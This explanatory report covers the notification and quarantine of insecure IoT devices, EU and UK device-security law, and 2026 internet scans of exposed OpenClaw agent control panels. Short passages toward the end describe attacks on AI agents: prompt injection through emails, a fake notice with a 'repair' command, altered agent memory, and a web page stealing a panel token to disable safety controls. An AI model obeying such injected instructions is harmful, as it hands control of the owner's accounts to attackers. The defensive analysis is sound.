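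## Japan's NOTICE and Dutch quarantine: finding insecure devices and telling their owners

A scan can find an insecure camera's internet address, but usually only the internet provider knows which customer has that address, so the person who found the camera can't warn its owner directly. Japan has built a national warning program that relies on providers to identify these customers. In the Netherlands, researchers have tested whether a provider's warnings work better when it also cuts off the customer's connection.

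### How NOTICE finds devices

NOTICE (National Operation Towards IoT Clean Environment) is a joint project of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, internet providers and NICT, a state research institute. Since 20 February 2019, NICT has tried to log in to devices across Japan with easily guessed passwords. Doing this to a stranger's device is ordinarily a crime, so parliament first had to change the law that sets NICT's tasks. According to the ministry, the change took effect on 1 November 2018 and allowed these login attempts for five years.

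*The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years*, by Eto and Kasama, describes how the project works. NICT contacts every address that belongs to a participating provider and notes which ones respond. It reads the text each device sends back, which often reveals the product and whether it asks for a login. Then it tries about 600 username and password pairs. If one works, NICT sends the provider a record of the connection with the address and the time. The provider looks up which customer had that address at that time and contacts them.

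This test mostly finds devices that malware hasn't reached yet. Kasama and Murakami point out in *Investigation of Abuse Risk of IoT Devices with Weak Password Settings* that Mirai shuts down Telnet on devices it infects, so a device that still lets NICT in over Telnet is probably uninfected. NOTICE has used NICT's network telescope to find infected devices since June 2019.

The obvious objection is privacy, because a state institute enters devices in people's homes, including cameras, without asking. The scheme's rules partly address this. NICT follows an approved plan and sends connection records to providers, leaving them to identify the customer. Unlike Hajime's author or the FBI, it doesn't change anything on the device. But owners have to trust that NICT does nothing more than log in, and in December 2023 parliament removed one safeguard, the time limit on NICT's power, making that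 power permanent.

### What NOTICE has found

In June 2020 NICT reported that it had surveyed about 110 million addresses at some 50 providers. About 100,000 devices accepted login attempts, and 2,259 of those had a weak password, according to Infosec Institute's *Japan's IoT scanning project looks for vulnerable IoT devices*.

The monthly number of devices with weak Telnet or SSH passwords peaked at 2,005 in December 2020 and had fallen 32% to 1,365 three years later. By then 82 providers were taking part, and the survey found about one such device for every 82,000 addresses. Eto and Kasama note that new devices kept appearing, so owners must have dealt with more devices than the drop in the total. However, NOTICE had no unwarned comparison group, and some owners would have replaced an old device anyway.

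NICT also began testing many devices' web login pages. In the 2023 fiscal year it sent providers 61,845 reports, counting a device each time it was found. Telnet and SSH would have accounted for only about 24,000 reports even if every month had matched the 2020 peak, so most of the total must have concerned web login pages.

Since April 2024 NICT has also looked for devices with known flaws in their built-in software. It identifies the model from the device's responses and checks a database of flaws, so it doesn't need to log in. The project now works with manufacturers too, and by December 2025 it included 96 providers and ten device makers, according to Takashima (2026), *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*.

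Some of NOTICE's largest successes required little action from owners. A provider serving apartment buildings blocked outside access to a router model built into the apartment walls, and detections of that model fell to about a tenth of their earlier level. In another case, the number of hosts spreading malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000 after the manufacturer released a fix and NOTICE began sending warnings.

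Infections have not disappeared. NICT counted up to 1,011 Mirai-infected devices a day in April 2025, according to *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (Eto, 2025). The June 2020 results gave an average of 162 a day for Mirai and similar malware. These figures don't suggest a decline, but they don't establish how much infections have grown either, because the first is a daily maximum and the second an average, and a device that changes address can be counted twice.

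### Cutting off infected customers

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, ran a randomized experiment with a European provider with several million customers. The provider already received daily reports of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation. When a customer's address appeared in a report, the provider could move the connection into a "walled garden", a quarantine that allowed access to only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and sources of clean-up tools. Customers who tried to visit any other site saw a page explaining the infection.

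On the page, the provider admitted that it couldn't tell which device had Mirai, but suggested it might be a video recorder, camera or printer. It asked the customer to list the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and give it a new password. Customers could then end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. They lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days, and anyone who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days.

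Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned customers with Mirai-infected devices to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. The last row of the table covers customers whom the provider had quarantined in the preceding months and given an older, more technical message.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
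| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine, new message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, old message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |

A customer counted as clean only after also staying out of the infection data for another 21 days. Quarantine worked significantly better than no notice (p = 0.036), but the groups were small, and the gain was about seven customers in 40. Neither email nor the clearer wording made a detectable difference.

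The high cleanup rate in the group without a notice fits the fact that any restart removes Mirai. On the provider's business network, where nobody got a notice either, only 58% of those infected were clean after 14 days, and the median infection lasted 198 hours. Çetin and colleagues suggest that businesses restart their equipment less often. An agent's host is also meant to stay on, so it may restart rarely too.

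The low reinfection rate is much harder to explain. Only five of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group were infected again in the following five months. Yet when the researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet, six caught malware again within 48 minutes. Some customers had unplugged the device for good or reset a router that had exposed it. But most customers in the group without a notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation. In the infection model, many households must have left the vulnerable population.

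The results may also overstate how well clean-ups work against newer malware. Rodríguez (2022) points out that earlier clean-ups benefited from malware that was stored only in memory, so a restart removed it, but some strains now survive a restart.

### What owners did with the advice

In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (2021), Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues describe a similar experiment they ran in the Netherlands in 2019. They phoned the customers two weeks later to ask what they had done. Of 177 customers, 95 answered. A mail server failure left only 16 people in the email group, so the useful comparison is between quarantine and no notice. Among those who answered, 90% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 51% of those who hadn't heard from the provider.

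Of the 50 respondents who had received a notice, 46 took at least one of the five recommended steps, but only 12 took all five. Following all the steps raised the estimated chance of a clean-up by 32%, while having other malware in the home lowered it by 54%. Many people found their own solution, such as disconnecting the device or, in one case, taking it to a recycling center.

Understanding the message had no significant effect on how many steps people took. About a third of the quarantined customers said they hadn't understood it, and all of those customers emailed the provider's abuse department. In the earlier experiment, a third of the quarantined customers mentioned running a virus scanner on their PC, which doesn't clean an infected camera, but most of them still got rid of Mirai.

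Respondents reported their own actions, and some may have exaggerated. They do seem to have known which devices they had. Shodan listed a device at the IP address of each of 36 respondents, and 35 of them had named that device.

A third of the respondents said the affected device was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap mini-computer popular with hobbyists. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Domoticz, home-automation software that people often install on a Raspberry Pi. Domoticz users probably resemble the owners of home agents more than camera owners do. Even in the group that got no notice, eight of 45 respondents had installed a software update on their own.

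### Notices to server operators and website owners

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts web traffic. Like MongoBleed, it let attackers read fragments of a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers looked up the abuse contact for each vulnerable server, then emailed half of the contacts on 28 April and the rest on 7 May.

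After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting for a notice. The effect was larger than that of email on Mirai victims, but the measure was lenient because a contact counted as having begun if a single server on its list was patched. After the second round of emails, both groups levelled off at around 57%.

All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed. They most often said they hadn't fixed the vulnerable servers because they didn't control them or because their own scans had missed them.

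Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, studied 581 German websites that attackers had altered to redirect visitors from search engines to fraudulent shops. Owners who received a notice were significantly more likely to fix their site than those who didn't, but 58% of the notified sites remained unfixed.

### Germany's redirection of BADBOX

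In December 2024 Germany's information security agency, the BSI, cut off up to 30,000 devices infected with BADBOX malware from the criminals' control servers, without waiting for the owners to act (Paganini, 2024, *German agency BSI sinkholed a botnet of 30,000 devices infected with BadBox*). The devices included photo frames and streaming devices, according to The Record. Internet providers with more than 100,000 customers were legally required to send the devices' traffic to a sinkhole instead. The legal basis was section 7c of the BSI Act, according to it-daily's *BadBox malware*.

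BSI's *Notification of a botnet infection from your provider* explains that the agency also passes the addresses that sinkholes record to providers, which write to the customers. Since the malware came with the device, an owner could do little except disconnect it. In the meantime, the redirection made the device less dangerous, but only while providers kept the redirection in place and the malware kept contacting servers the BSI knew about.

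### What made notices work

A notice has to reach somebody who controls the machine. More than 87% of the Mirai addresses that Çetin and colleagues observed belonged to consumer broadband networks, whose operators can identify the customer. The Heartbleed researchers had only each network's abuse contact, who often had to pass the message on. The national programs against Conficker found that having the right data isn't enough if nobody uses it.

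The owner also has to notice the message and believe it. Takashima reports a test in which people in a mock living room went through emails that included a NOTICE warning. Only 5% identified it as a message that concerned them. About half of all participants hadn't noticed it, and another 40% took it for spam or thought it had nothing to do with them. The setting was artificial, but the owners of hacked German websites gave similar reasons in interviews. A more official sender may not help much. Hennig and colleagues found no significant difference between notices from a university, a hosting company and the BSI's emergency team. Quarantine doesn't rely on the owner noticing an email. All 18 interviewed customers who had seen the new quarantine page remembered it, compared with eight of the 16 who had only been sent an email.

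There must also be something the owner can do. Japanese providers told NICT that customers can't act without knowing which device is at fault, and that warning them about a device with no remedy is pointless. The Heartbleed researchers left out printers, cameras and other embedded devices for a similar reason. The advice to Mirai victims was vague, but anyone could manage the crude remedy of switching off every suspicious device.

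Finally, ignoring the notice has to have consequences for the owner. Three-quarters of the quarantined Dutch customers said they had acted at least partly to get their internet back. Hennig and colleagues also cite an experiment on websites that broke privacy rules, in which mentioning fines significantly increased the share of owners who complied.

Quarantine is expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers in the first experiment called the help desk. In the group that got the older message, 18 of 97 said they couldn't work, and five threatened to cancel their contract. The provider pays for this, while most of the benefit goes to strangers the botnet would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues think this is why few providers use quarantine, and suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable.

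### Who could find and warn an agent's owner

A survey like NOTICE would miss many personal agents. An agent can fetch chat messages and send prompts through outgoing connections, so it doesn't need to accept incoming ones. At home, the router blocks scans anyway. On a rented server, a scan might find an SSH login, but that doesn't show that an agent runs there. An agent is easy to find only if its owner has exposed its control page.

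A network telescope wouldn't help much either. It would record the host if ordinary malware on it began scanning for victims, but not if an attacker had altered MEMORY.md or a neglected agent was sending abusive emails.

The companies that serve the agent are better placed. An internet provider could notice 48 bursts of encrypted traffic a day to a model company, which would suggest an agent on a half-hour timer, but it couldn't read them. A hosting company knows who pays for the server and can suspend it, much as the Dutch provider quarantined a home. The model company also has billing details, and it receives the prompts. It might be able to recognize neglect, which a scan of a webcam can't reveal, if an account had sent nothing but timer prompts for two months, for instance.

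This view has gaps. If a thief runs an agent on a stolen API key, the billing details identify the victim of the theft, who can at least cancel the key. An agent that uses an open-weight model on the owner's hardware doesn't rely on a model company to run it. Searching prompts for signs of trouble would also be more intrusive than anything NICT does, because the prompts can contain the owner's email and files.

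Getting the owner to read and believe a warning could be harder than it was with cameras. If the agent sorts the owner's email, it may file the notice before anyone reads it. An attacker could also send a fake security notice with a "repair" command for the agent to run, so an agent that acted on such messages would be easy to hijack. A notice on the hosting or model company's billing page would be safer, but the owner would have to visit the page to see it.

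An agent is easier to deal with than most insecure devices, because its owner can stop it and cancel its key without having to work out which of 24 devices is at fault. If the owner ignores a notice and the hosting company suspends the server, an owner who relies on the agent will respond quickly. One who has forgotten it may never notice the suspension, but the agent will have stopped.

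## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: who must keep software secure

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, regulates the companies that sell devices and software. It applies earlier than warnings and quarantine, which come after an insecure device is already in somebody's home. The Act covers almost any product that connects to another device or a network, from webcams to phone apps.

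The Act is more lenient towards open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and share. OpenClaw is open source, so the duty to keep an agent secure depends largely on whether somebody earns money from supplying it.

### What manufacturers must do

Annex I of the Act sets out the main requirements. A product must go on sale without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Where applicable, it must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. The manufacturer must fix flaws without delay, and normally free of charge, during a support period.

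Many of the products that attackers took over in the past would have broken these rules. The cameras that Mirai infected shared factory passwords, and early versions of MongoDB let anyone in by default. The Act also covers forgotten components such as the Boa web server. Manufacturers must check the components they use, for instance by confirming that they still get security updates, and must handle flaws in the whole product.

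The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, the support period must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Many household devices get updates for less than five years today. The period must also reflect how long people will use the product, so a manufacturer that expects customers to keep a router for ten years would find it hard to defend supporting it for only five.

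Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

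*Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) explains that malicious code running in a product can count as a severe incident even if nobody has found a flaw. A company whose update system sent out malware would therefore have to report it, but someone who bought a plugin to plant malware is unlikely to do so.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market. It also continues after support ends, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A manufacturer may therefore have to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in an old router, yet have no duty to fix the flaw.

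### When the rules apply

The Act came into force in December 2024, but most of its requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. A router that a manufacturer puts on the EU market after that date must comply even if its design is older.

Old software could stay partly outside the rules for much longer. Another download of the same version doesn't count as a new product, and an update counts as one only if it is a "substantial modification", such as one that changes the program's purpose or adds unforeseen risk. Even then, if the program was on the market before December 2027, the Commission expects only the modified part to comply.

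The dates remain in place after the Commission proposed amendments to EU digital law, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. The proposal's title, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), doesn't list the Act among the laws to amend. The Commission also repeated both dates in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the consolidated version has the same date as the original, so the change was probably a correction to the text.

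### Manufacturers, stewards and volunteers

The full rules apply to open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially. To count as open source, software must have a free license and publicly available code, so a company that shows its code only to paying customers doesn't get the lighter treatment.

Charging a price is the clearest sign of commercial supply. Software can also count as commercial if its publisher uses it to sell other services, or requires users to provide personal data for purposes such as advertising.

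The Act is less clear about donations. Its introduction mentions donations that exceed the software's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but also says that accepting donations without intending to profit isn't commercial. The guidance says that a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs. However, it treats donations as a price if in practice people must donate to get the software or some of its functions.

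The people who publish the software and control its releases, usually called maintainers, are responsible for keeping it secure. Someone who only contributes code to another person's project has no duties under the Act.

The Act also creates the role of open-source software steward, an organization that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable, without selling the software itself. For example, the Linux Foundation's legal entities will act as stewards for the projects they host and handle those projects' reporting, according to LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects*.

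| | Manufacturer | Steward | Individual who doesn't monetize the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I security requirements | yes | no, but needs a written security policy | no |
| Security updates for a set period | yes | no | no |
| Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | yes | only as far as it is involved in development | no |
| Fines | up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | none | none |

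The figure for the maximum fine comes from the law firm BCLP. The European Commission confirms that stewards don't face fines. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but they still have to report.

Lawyers and developers disagree about whether one company can be both a manufacturer and a steward. The English text defines a steward as "a legal person, other than a manufacturer". OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* concludes that nobody can be both. Fermigier points out that the French text reads "other than *the* manufacturer", which would let a company be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another. The guidance allows both roles even for two editions of the same program, one paid and one free.

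All language versions of the Act are equally binding, but the Commission's guidance has no legal force. Companies that give away a free edition and sell a paid one are therefore relying on an interpretation that the Commission can revise and the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

### Who would be responsible for an agent

The Act clearly answers some questions about who must keep an agent framework such as OpenClaw secure, but others depend on how the Commission and the courts apply rules written before such agents were common.

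The Act doesn't cover an individual who maintains a framework and earns nothing from it, because unmonetized open-source software isn't commercial and only an organization can be a steward.

A foundation that published OpenClaw would probably be a steward. This interpretation depends on whether OpenClaw is "intended for commercial activities". Many people install it for private use, but hosting companies also advertise it, and under the Act's introduction the phrase covers software meant for integration into commercial services. As a steward, the foundation would need a security policy, but it wouldn't have to turn on automatic updates, which OpenClaw leaves off by default.

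If the publisher sold a paid edition, it would be the manufacturer of that edition. It would probably also be the manufacturer of the free edition if it sold access to a language model through it, since the software would then help sell another service. If an owner buys model access from an unrelated company, that presumably doesn't make the framework commercial, because the publisher earns nothing from the sale.

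Unlike camera makers, manufacturers of agents would have to deal with prompt injection, a known way to misuse any agent that reads outside material. No update reliably stops it. If it counts as a known exploitable flaw under the Act, a company might be unable to sell such an agent legally. If it doesn't, an agent could meet the Act's requirement on such flaws and still follow instructions hidden in an email.

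The Act has no specific rule on prompt injection. Under the guidance, a manufacturer must assess the risks and may have to change what the product does if the available safeguards aren't enough. For an agent, that could mean having it ask for approval before it sends money or changes its own memory. This is an interpretation, though it seems the most sensible one.

The Act covers software that users run themselves and generally excludes software that runs remotely. A company that runs OpenClaw on its own servers and gives customers access through a web page would therefore probably have no duties under the Act for that service. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, sets security rules for cloud companies, but generally only for medium-sized and larger ones. A start-up with 20 employees and little revenue could fall outside both laws.

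That changes if the company also supplies a phone app that needs the hosted agent to work. The app is a product, and the Act treats remote software as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without that software. But the manufacturer must also have designed the remote software or had it designed, and it's doubtful that an unmodified copy of OpenClaw meets this condition.

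It's also unclear how the Act applies when a company rents out a server with OpenClaw installed, because the customer operates the software but on the company's machine. A company that sold a mini-computer with OpenClaw installed would be much easier to classify, because it would be the manufacturer of the whole product.

A volunteer who publishes a free skill has no duties either. The *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers*, from OpenSSF, an industry-backed group for open-source security, says that under the Act unpaid maintainers "don't have to do anything at all". A marketplace that only hosts the skill doesn't count as supplying it. A company that builds the skill into a paid product has to check it.

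If the skill is software, selling it would normally make the volunteer a manufacturer. The Act defines software as computer code, but a skill may consist entirely of English instructions for the model. A court might decide that such instructions work like code, or that they are only text. The Act would also do little about a skill that changed hands, because it exempts free software. A new owner who kept the skill free would not have to tell users about the takeover, although planting malware would still be a crime.

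A hobbyist who runs an agent at home has no duties under the Act, because running software isn't supplying it. This remains true if the hobbyist changes the agent framework and shares the result for free, but selling the modified version could make the hobbyist a manufacturer.

### What open-source developers objected to

Soon after the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, open-source developers warned that "commercial activity" was vague enough to include volunteers, who would then have had a large company's legal duties without its income. *EU CRA* calls these worries justified and describes the changes lawmakers made in response. The final text states that free software isn't commercial if its maker doesn't monetize it, and that contributors aren't responsible for other people's projects. It also gives stewards lighter duties.

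The Commission made further concessions in the guidance after a public consultation. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had worried that common ways of sharing code might not qualify as open source and that every small update might restart the five-year support period. The Commission settled both points in developers' favor. The group had also asked that organizations giving a project only incidental support not be treated as stewards, but the Commission did not grant that exemption.

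Some objections concern pressure from customers more than the law itself. The Act allows for voluntary attestations that a piece of open-source software meets certain security standards. OpenSSF's *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* argues that companies would start to demand these attestations in contracts and use them to shift liability onto maintainers, who can't control how others use their code. This concern is reasonable because a volunteer may find it hard to refuse a large company. But under the Act, companies that use the software are also meant to be able to request and pay for an attestation themselves, which would avoid some of the problem.

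The Act also doesn't pay maintainers. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and, where applicable, share its fix. This could save a volunteer some work, but someone still has to review and publish the fix. If the component has no maintainer, the manufacturer only has to protect its own product, and other users of the component may never get the fix. These rules would have given Dominic Tarr no more reason to keep maintaining event-stream.

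Preparation has been slow. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an OpenSSF warning that 66% of people who work on open-source software were unaware of the Act and unready for it. The figure is less worrying because OpenSSF also says that almost all open-source projects have no duties under the Act. The official delays may matter more. In September 2026, Fermigier noted that the EU had not yet published any of the harmonized technical standards that would help manufacturers show compliance. The attestation program didn't exist yet either.

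### Britain's ban on default passwords

Britain began with a much shorter list of requirements. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reports of security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates.

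Unlike the EU, Britain doesn't set a minimum support period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short one. The British law covers devices but not programs sold or given away separately, so it wouldn't apply to OpenClaw. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

It's hard to tell how much the ban has achieved. It applies only to products supplied after it took effect, so a camera bought the month before could stay in use into the 2030s. In the infection model, the ban reduces the number of new vulnerable devices, but the existing ones disappear only as owners replace or repair them. This can take years, as it did with old versions of Jupyter Notebook.

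A fall in British infections wouldn't prove that the law worked, because manufacturers sell the same models in many countries and had already begun to drop shared passwords. The best test would be to survey devices for weak passwords repeatedly, as Japan does, and sort them by date of sale. Manufacturers' statements about support periods are easier to check, but they show only that a company has met the requirement to publish them.

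Even full compliance would leave attackers other ways in. Kimwolf took over TV boxes through a debugging service that required no password. The EU's broader requirement for secure default settings should cover that kind of mistake, and it will apply to programs as well as devices. But it is harder to enforce, because an inspector can quickly check whether two cameras have the same password but may need weeks to judge whether all of a router's settings are secure.

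### Owners who never update

The British and EU laws both place their duties on suppliers. An owner can buy a router that meets every requirement, turn off automatic updates and keep using it for years after support ends without breaking the Act. The measurements of patch lag show that long delays are common even when a fix is free and easy to install.

The Act makes neglect less likely, mainly through automatic updates, although these failed to reach many of the WordPress sites in the German study. Manufacturers must also tell buyers when support will end and, where technically feasible, show a notice when it does. An owner who never opens the router's settings might not see that notice.

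Extending the duty to private owners would be difficult, because authorities would have to identify them through their internet providers, and some owners would have no update to install. A duty on internet providers to quarantine infected customers would be easier to enforce, but it would apply only after an infection, and the customers would bear much of the inconvenience.

The gap is wider for personal agents, because they may have no manufacturer. A home agent could combine a free framework from an individual developer, skills from volunteers and a free open-weight model on a computer bought before December 2027. The Act might then not require anyone to provide security updates for any part of it.

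## OpenClaw in 2026: whether personal agents repeat the pattern

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties don't apply until December 2027, so for now the security of an OpenClaw agent depends on its developers and its owner. The earlier cases suggest that unsafe settings will spread as fast as the program does, and that developers will release fixes promptly but owners will install them slowly. They also suggest that publicity will reduce the number of exposed machines but leave some that nobody looks after. Security companies have scanned the internet for OpenClaw since January 2026, so these predictions can be checked.

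### Counting exposed control panels

OpenClaw's control panel is a web page where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. An installation is exposed if strangers can load that page from the internet. MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who had found hundreds of exposed panels by 25 January. The researcher read the logins for connected applications in a configuration file and gained full control of the container the agent ran in by typing requests into the chat.

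The table shows how the counts changed. The 31 January count comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes daily scans by the security company Bitsight, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports the first result from another company, SecurityScorecard. The figures of 135,000 and 63,070 come from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The remaining counts come from Censys' annual report, as covered in Pogorelec's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026).

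| Date in 2026 | Exposed | Scanner | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Censys | control panels |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | panels with "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" in the title |
| 27 January to 8 February | more than 30,000 | Bitsight | every installation seen on the usual port in daily scans |
| 9 February | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard | mainly pages with OpenClaw's icon |
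| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | figure from a live dashboard |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys | installations that responded on four ports |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys | control panels |
| July | more than 54,000 | Censys | control panels |

Much of the difference between the early February counts comes from how each company counted. SecurityScorecard first searched for the panel's title and found 24,034 installations, close to Censys' count. It then searched for OpenClaw's browser-tab icon and found 40,214, but only 23,505 showed an active control panel, according to SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*. Bitsight's total includes machines that had gone offline before the last scan and leaves out any that used a different port.

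The 135,000 figure seems too high for the number of installations online at one time. Censys found fewer than half as many at the end of March, after weeks of rapid growth. SecurityScorecard also links 53,300 exposed installations to earlier breaches on a page that counts only 42,900 addresses, so it seems to count many addresses more than once. Some public trackers list far more installations. The one that fanweixiao describes in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* lists 605,904, about seven times Censys' April figure, and none of the dated scans supports a number that large.

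Censys' own counts are the best guide to the trend, but the jump from 63,070 to 85,478 within a week probably came more from a broader search than from new installations, because Li and colleagues found that OpenClaw's growth on GitHub had slowed sharply by late March.

Most of the exposed panels that Censys found in January still required a token, a secret string that works like a password, so not everyone who could reach a panel could use it. The MongoDB databases that attackers erased in 2017 let anyone in without a password.

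### Was OpenClaw open by default?

Whether OpenClaw accepted connections from the internet by default depended on how the owner installed it, and published accounts conflict. SecurityScorecard wrote that it accepted connections from the whole internet "out of the box", and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) repeated the claim. Censys wrote that it accepted connections only from the machine it ran on.

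*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) checks the claim against the code of an early February version. When OpenClaw was installed directly, its Gateway accepted only local connections by default. The supplied Docker configuration made it listen on every network interface, which containers need to receive outside traffic. The analysis is sympathetic to OpenClaw and rejects most of the criticism it examines, but it accepts the point about Docker and cites the relevant line of code. Like MongoDB's old default, the Docker setting is dangerous mainly on a rented server with a public address.

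Owners who started with the safe setting often had a reason to change it, because they wanted to reach their agent from anywhere. Cruz describes two ways they set up this access. Some opened the Gateway to other networks and, on the first visit, got an error message that named the option for switching off the check that caused it. Others put a second web server in front of OpenClaw to forward requests. Every request then appeared to come from the same machine, so OpenClaw might not ask for a login at all. When it did require a password, it accepted the single letter "a". Versions released before the final name change could run without any login.

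Exposure grew along with public interest. Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked on 27 January, and the number of installations Bitsight detected rose 177% from that day to the next. Cruz also notes that influencers were recommending cloud servers for OpenClaw while warning viewers that it had no guardrails.

The developers have since added some safer options without requiring them. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, has a new sandbox that isolates untrusted code, but it is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

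### Quick fixes, slow updates

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. In late February, 150 arrived in twelve days while the developers were still merging fixes for the previous batch. By 15 May the total was 602, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). The average was nearly six a day, so an owner who updated once a month would have accumulated about 170 known problems between updates. The total partly reflects how many researchers were looking, and many of the flaws were minor.

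One of the serious flaws exposed even agents that accepted only local connections, because the owner's own browser made the connection to the attacker. If the owner opened a malicious web page, the page could obtain the token from the control panel, and the attacker could then turn off OpenClaw's safety controls and run commands. The developers released a fix on 29 January, several days before the flaw became public, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). In February they fixed another flaw, which IBM describes as letting malicious websites guess their way into locally running agents.

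Owners were slower to install the January fix. Up to eleven days after its release, about 78% of the 23,505 active control panels in SecurityScorecard's data still lacked it. The project took its current name, OpenClaw, in the version with the fix, but 39.5% of all panels were still titled Clawdbot and 38.5% Moltbot, its two earlier names.

At a constant rate, that would give a half-life of about a month. Existing owners probably took longer, since some of the 22% with the current name were new installations. A rough comparison between two scanners also suggests that the old names disappeared slowly. Censys found 21,639 panels with the old names on 31 January, and SecurityScorecard still found about 18,300 in early February. Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot installations rise after the project dropped that name. Cruz could not explain the rise, but old tutorials and outdated server images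 are plausible causes, as they were for MongoDB.

News reports of SecurityScorecard's findings also described 63% of installations as vulnerable, but only 12,812 as open to takeover, which is 32% of the installations or 45% of the addresses. The figures probably differ because the 63% covers any known flaw, while the 12,812 covers only flaws that let an attacker run programs on the machine. SecurityScorecard's updated page supports this reading, because it lists more than 24,000 installations with known flaws separately from 15,200 open to takeover. Its later figure of 35.4% is 15,200 divided by 42,900 addresses.

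About a third is therefore the better estimate for takeover, but it is only a rough upper bound, because it relies on signs such as version numbers and because an attacker using the January flaw also needed the owner to open a malicious page.

There seems to be no published count of OpenClaw versions after February, so it's unclear how many owners had installed the April fixes by the summer. The closest substitute is data on n8n, an automation platform that a descendant of Mirai has attacked. Censys could identify the version on 89% of exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw disclosed between December 2025 and May 2026. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the median server was 103 releases behind, or about four months. If that is read as a survival curve, the half-life is about four months, compared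 with 14 months for the home devices that Prakash and colleagues studied.

OpenClaw's automatic updater is off by default, so an owner typically runs one command to install a new version and another to restart the Gateway. Docker users download a new image and restart the container. Some releases require more care. For example, OpenClaw 2.0 moved stored sessions into a database, and *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises users to back up before upgrading. Someone who relies on an agent every day has a reason to delay such an upgrade.

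A long-term support version may help if it provides fixes without such changes. After the security company Trail of Bits found 24 flaws, the developers added fixes to both the newest and long-term support versions, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

### What users and developers reported

Scans can't show what goes wrong inside an agent. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied what people had reported. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit communities between January and July, used two language models to pick out possible security concerns, and checked the results by hand, which left 162 posts. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labeled as security-related in OpenClaw's official code repository.

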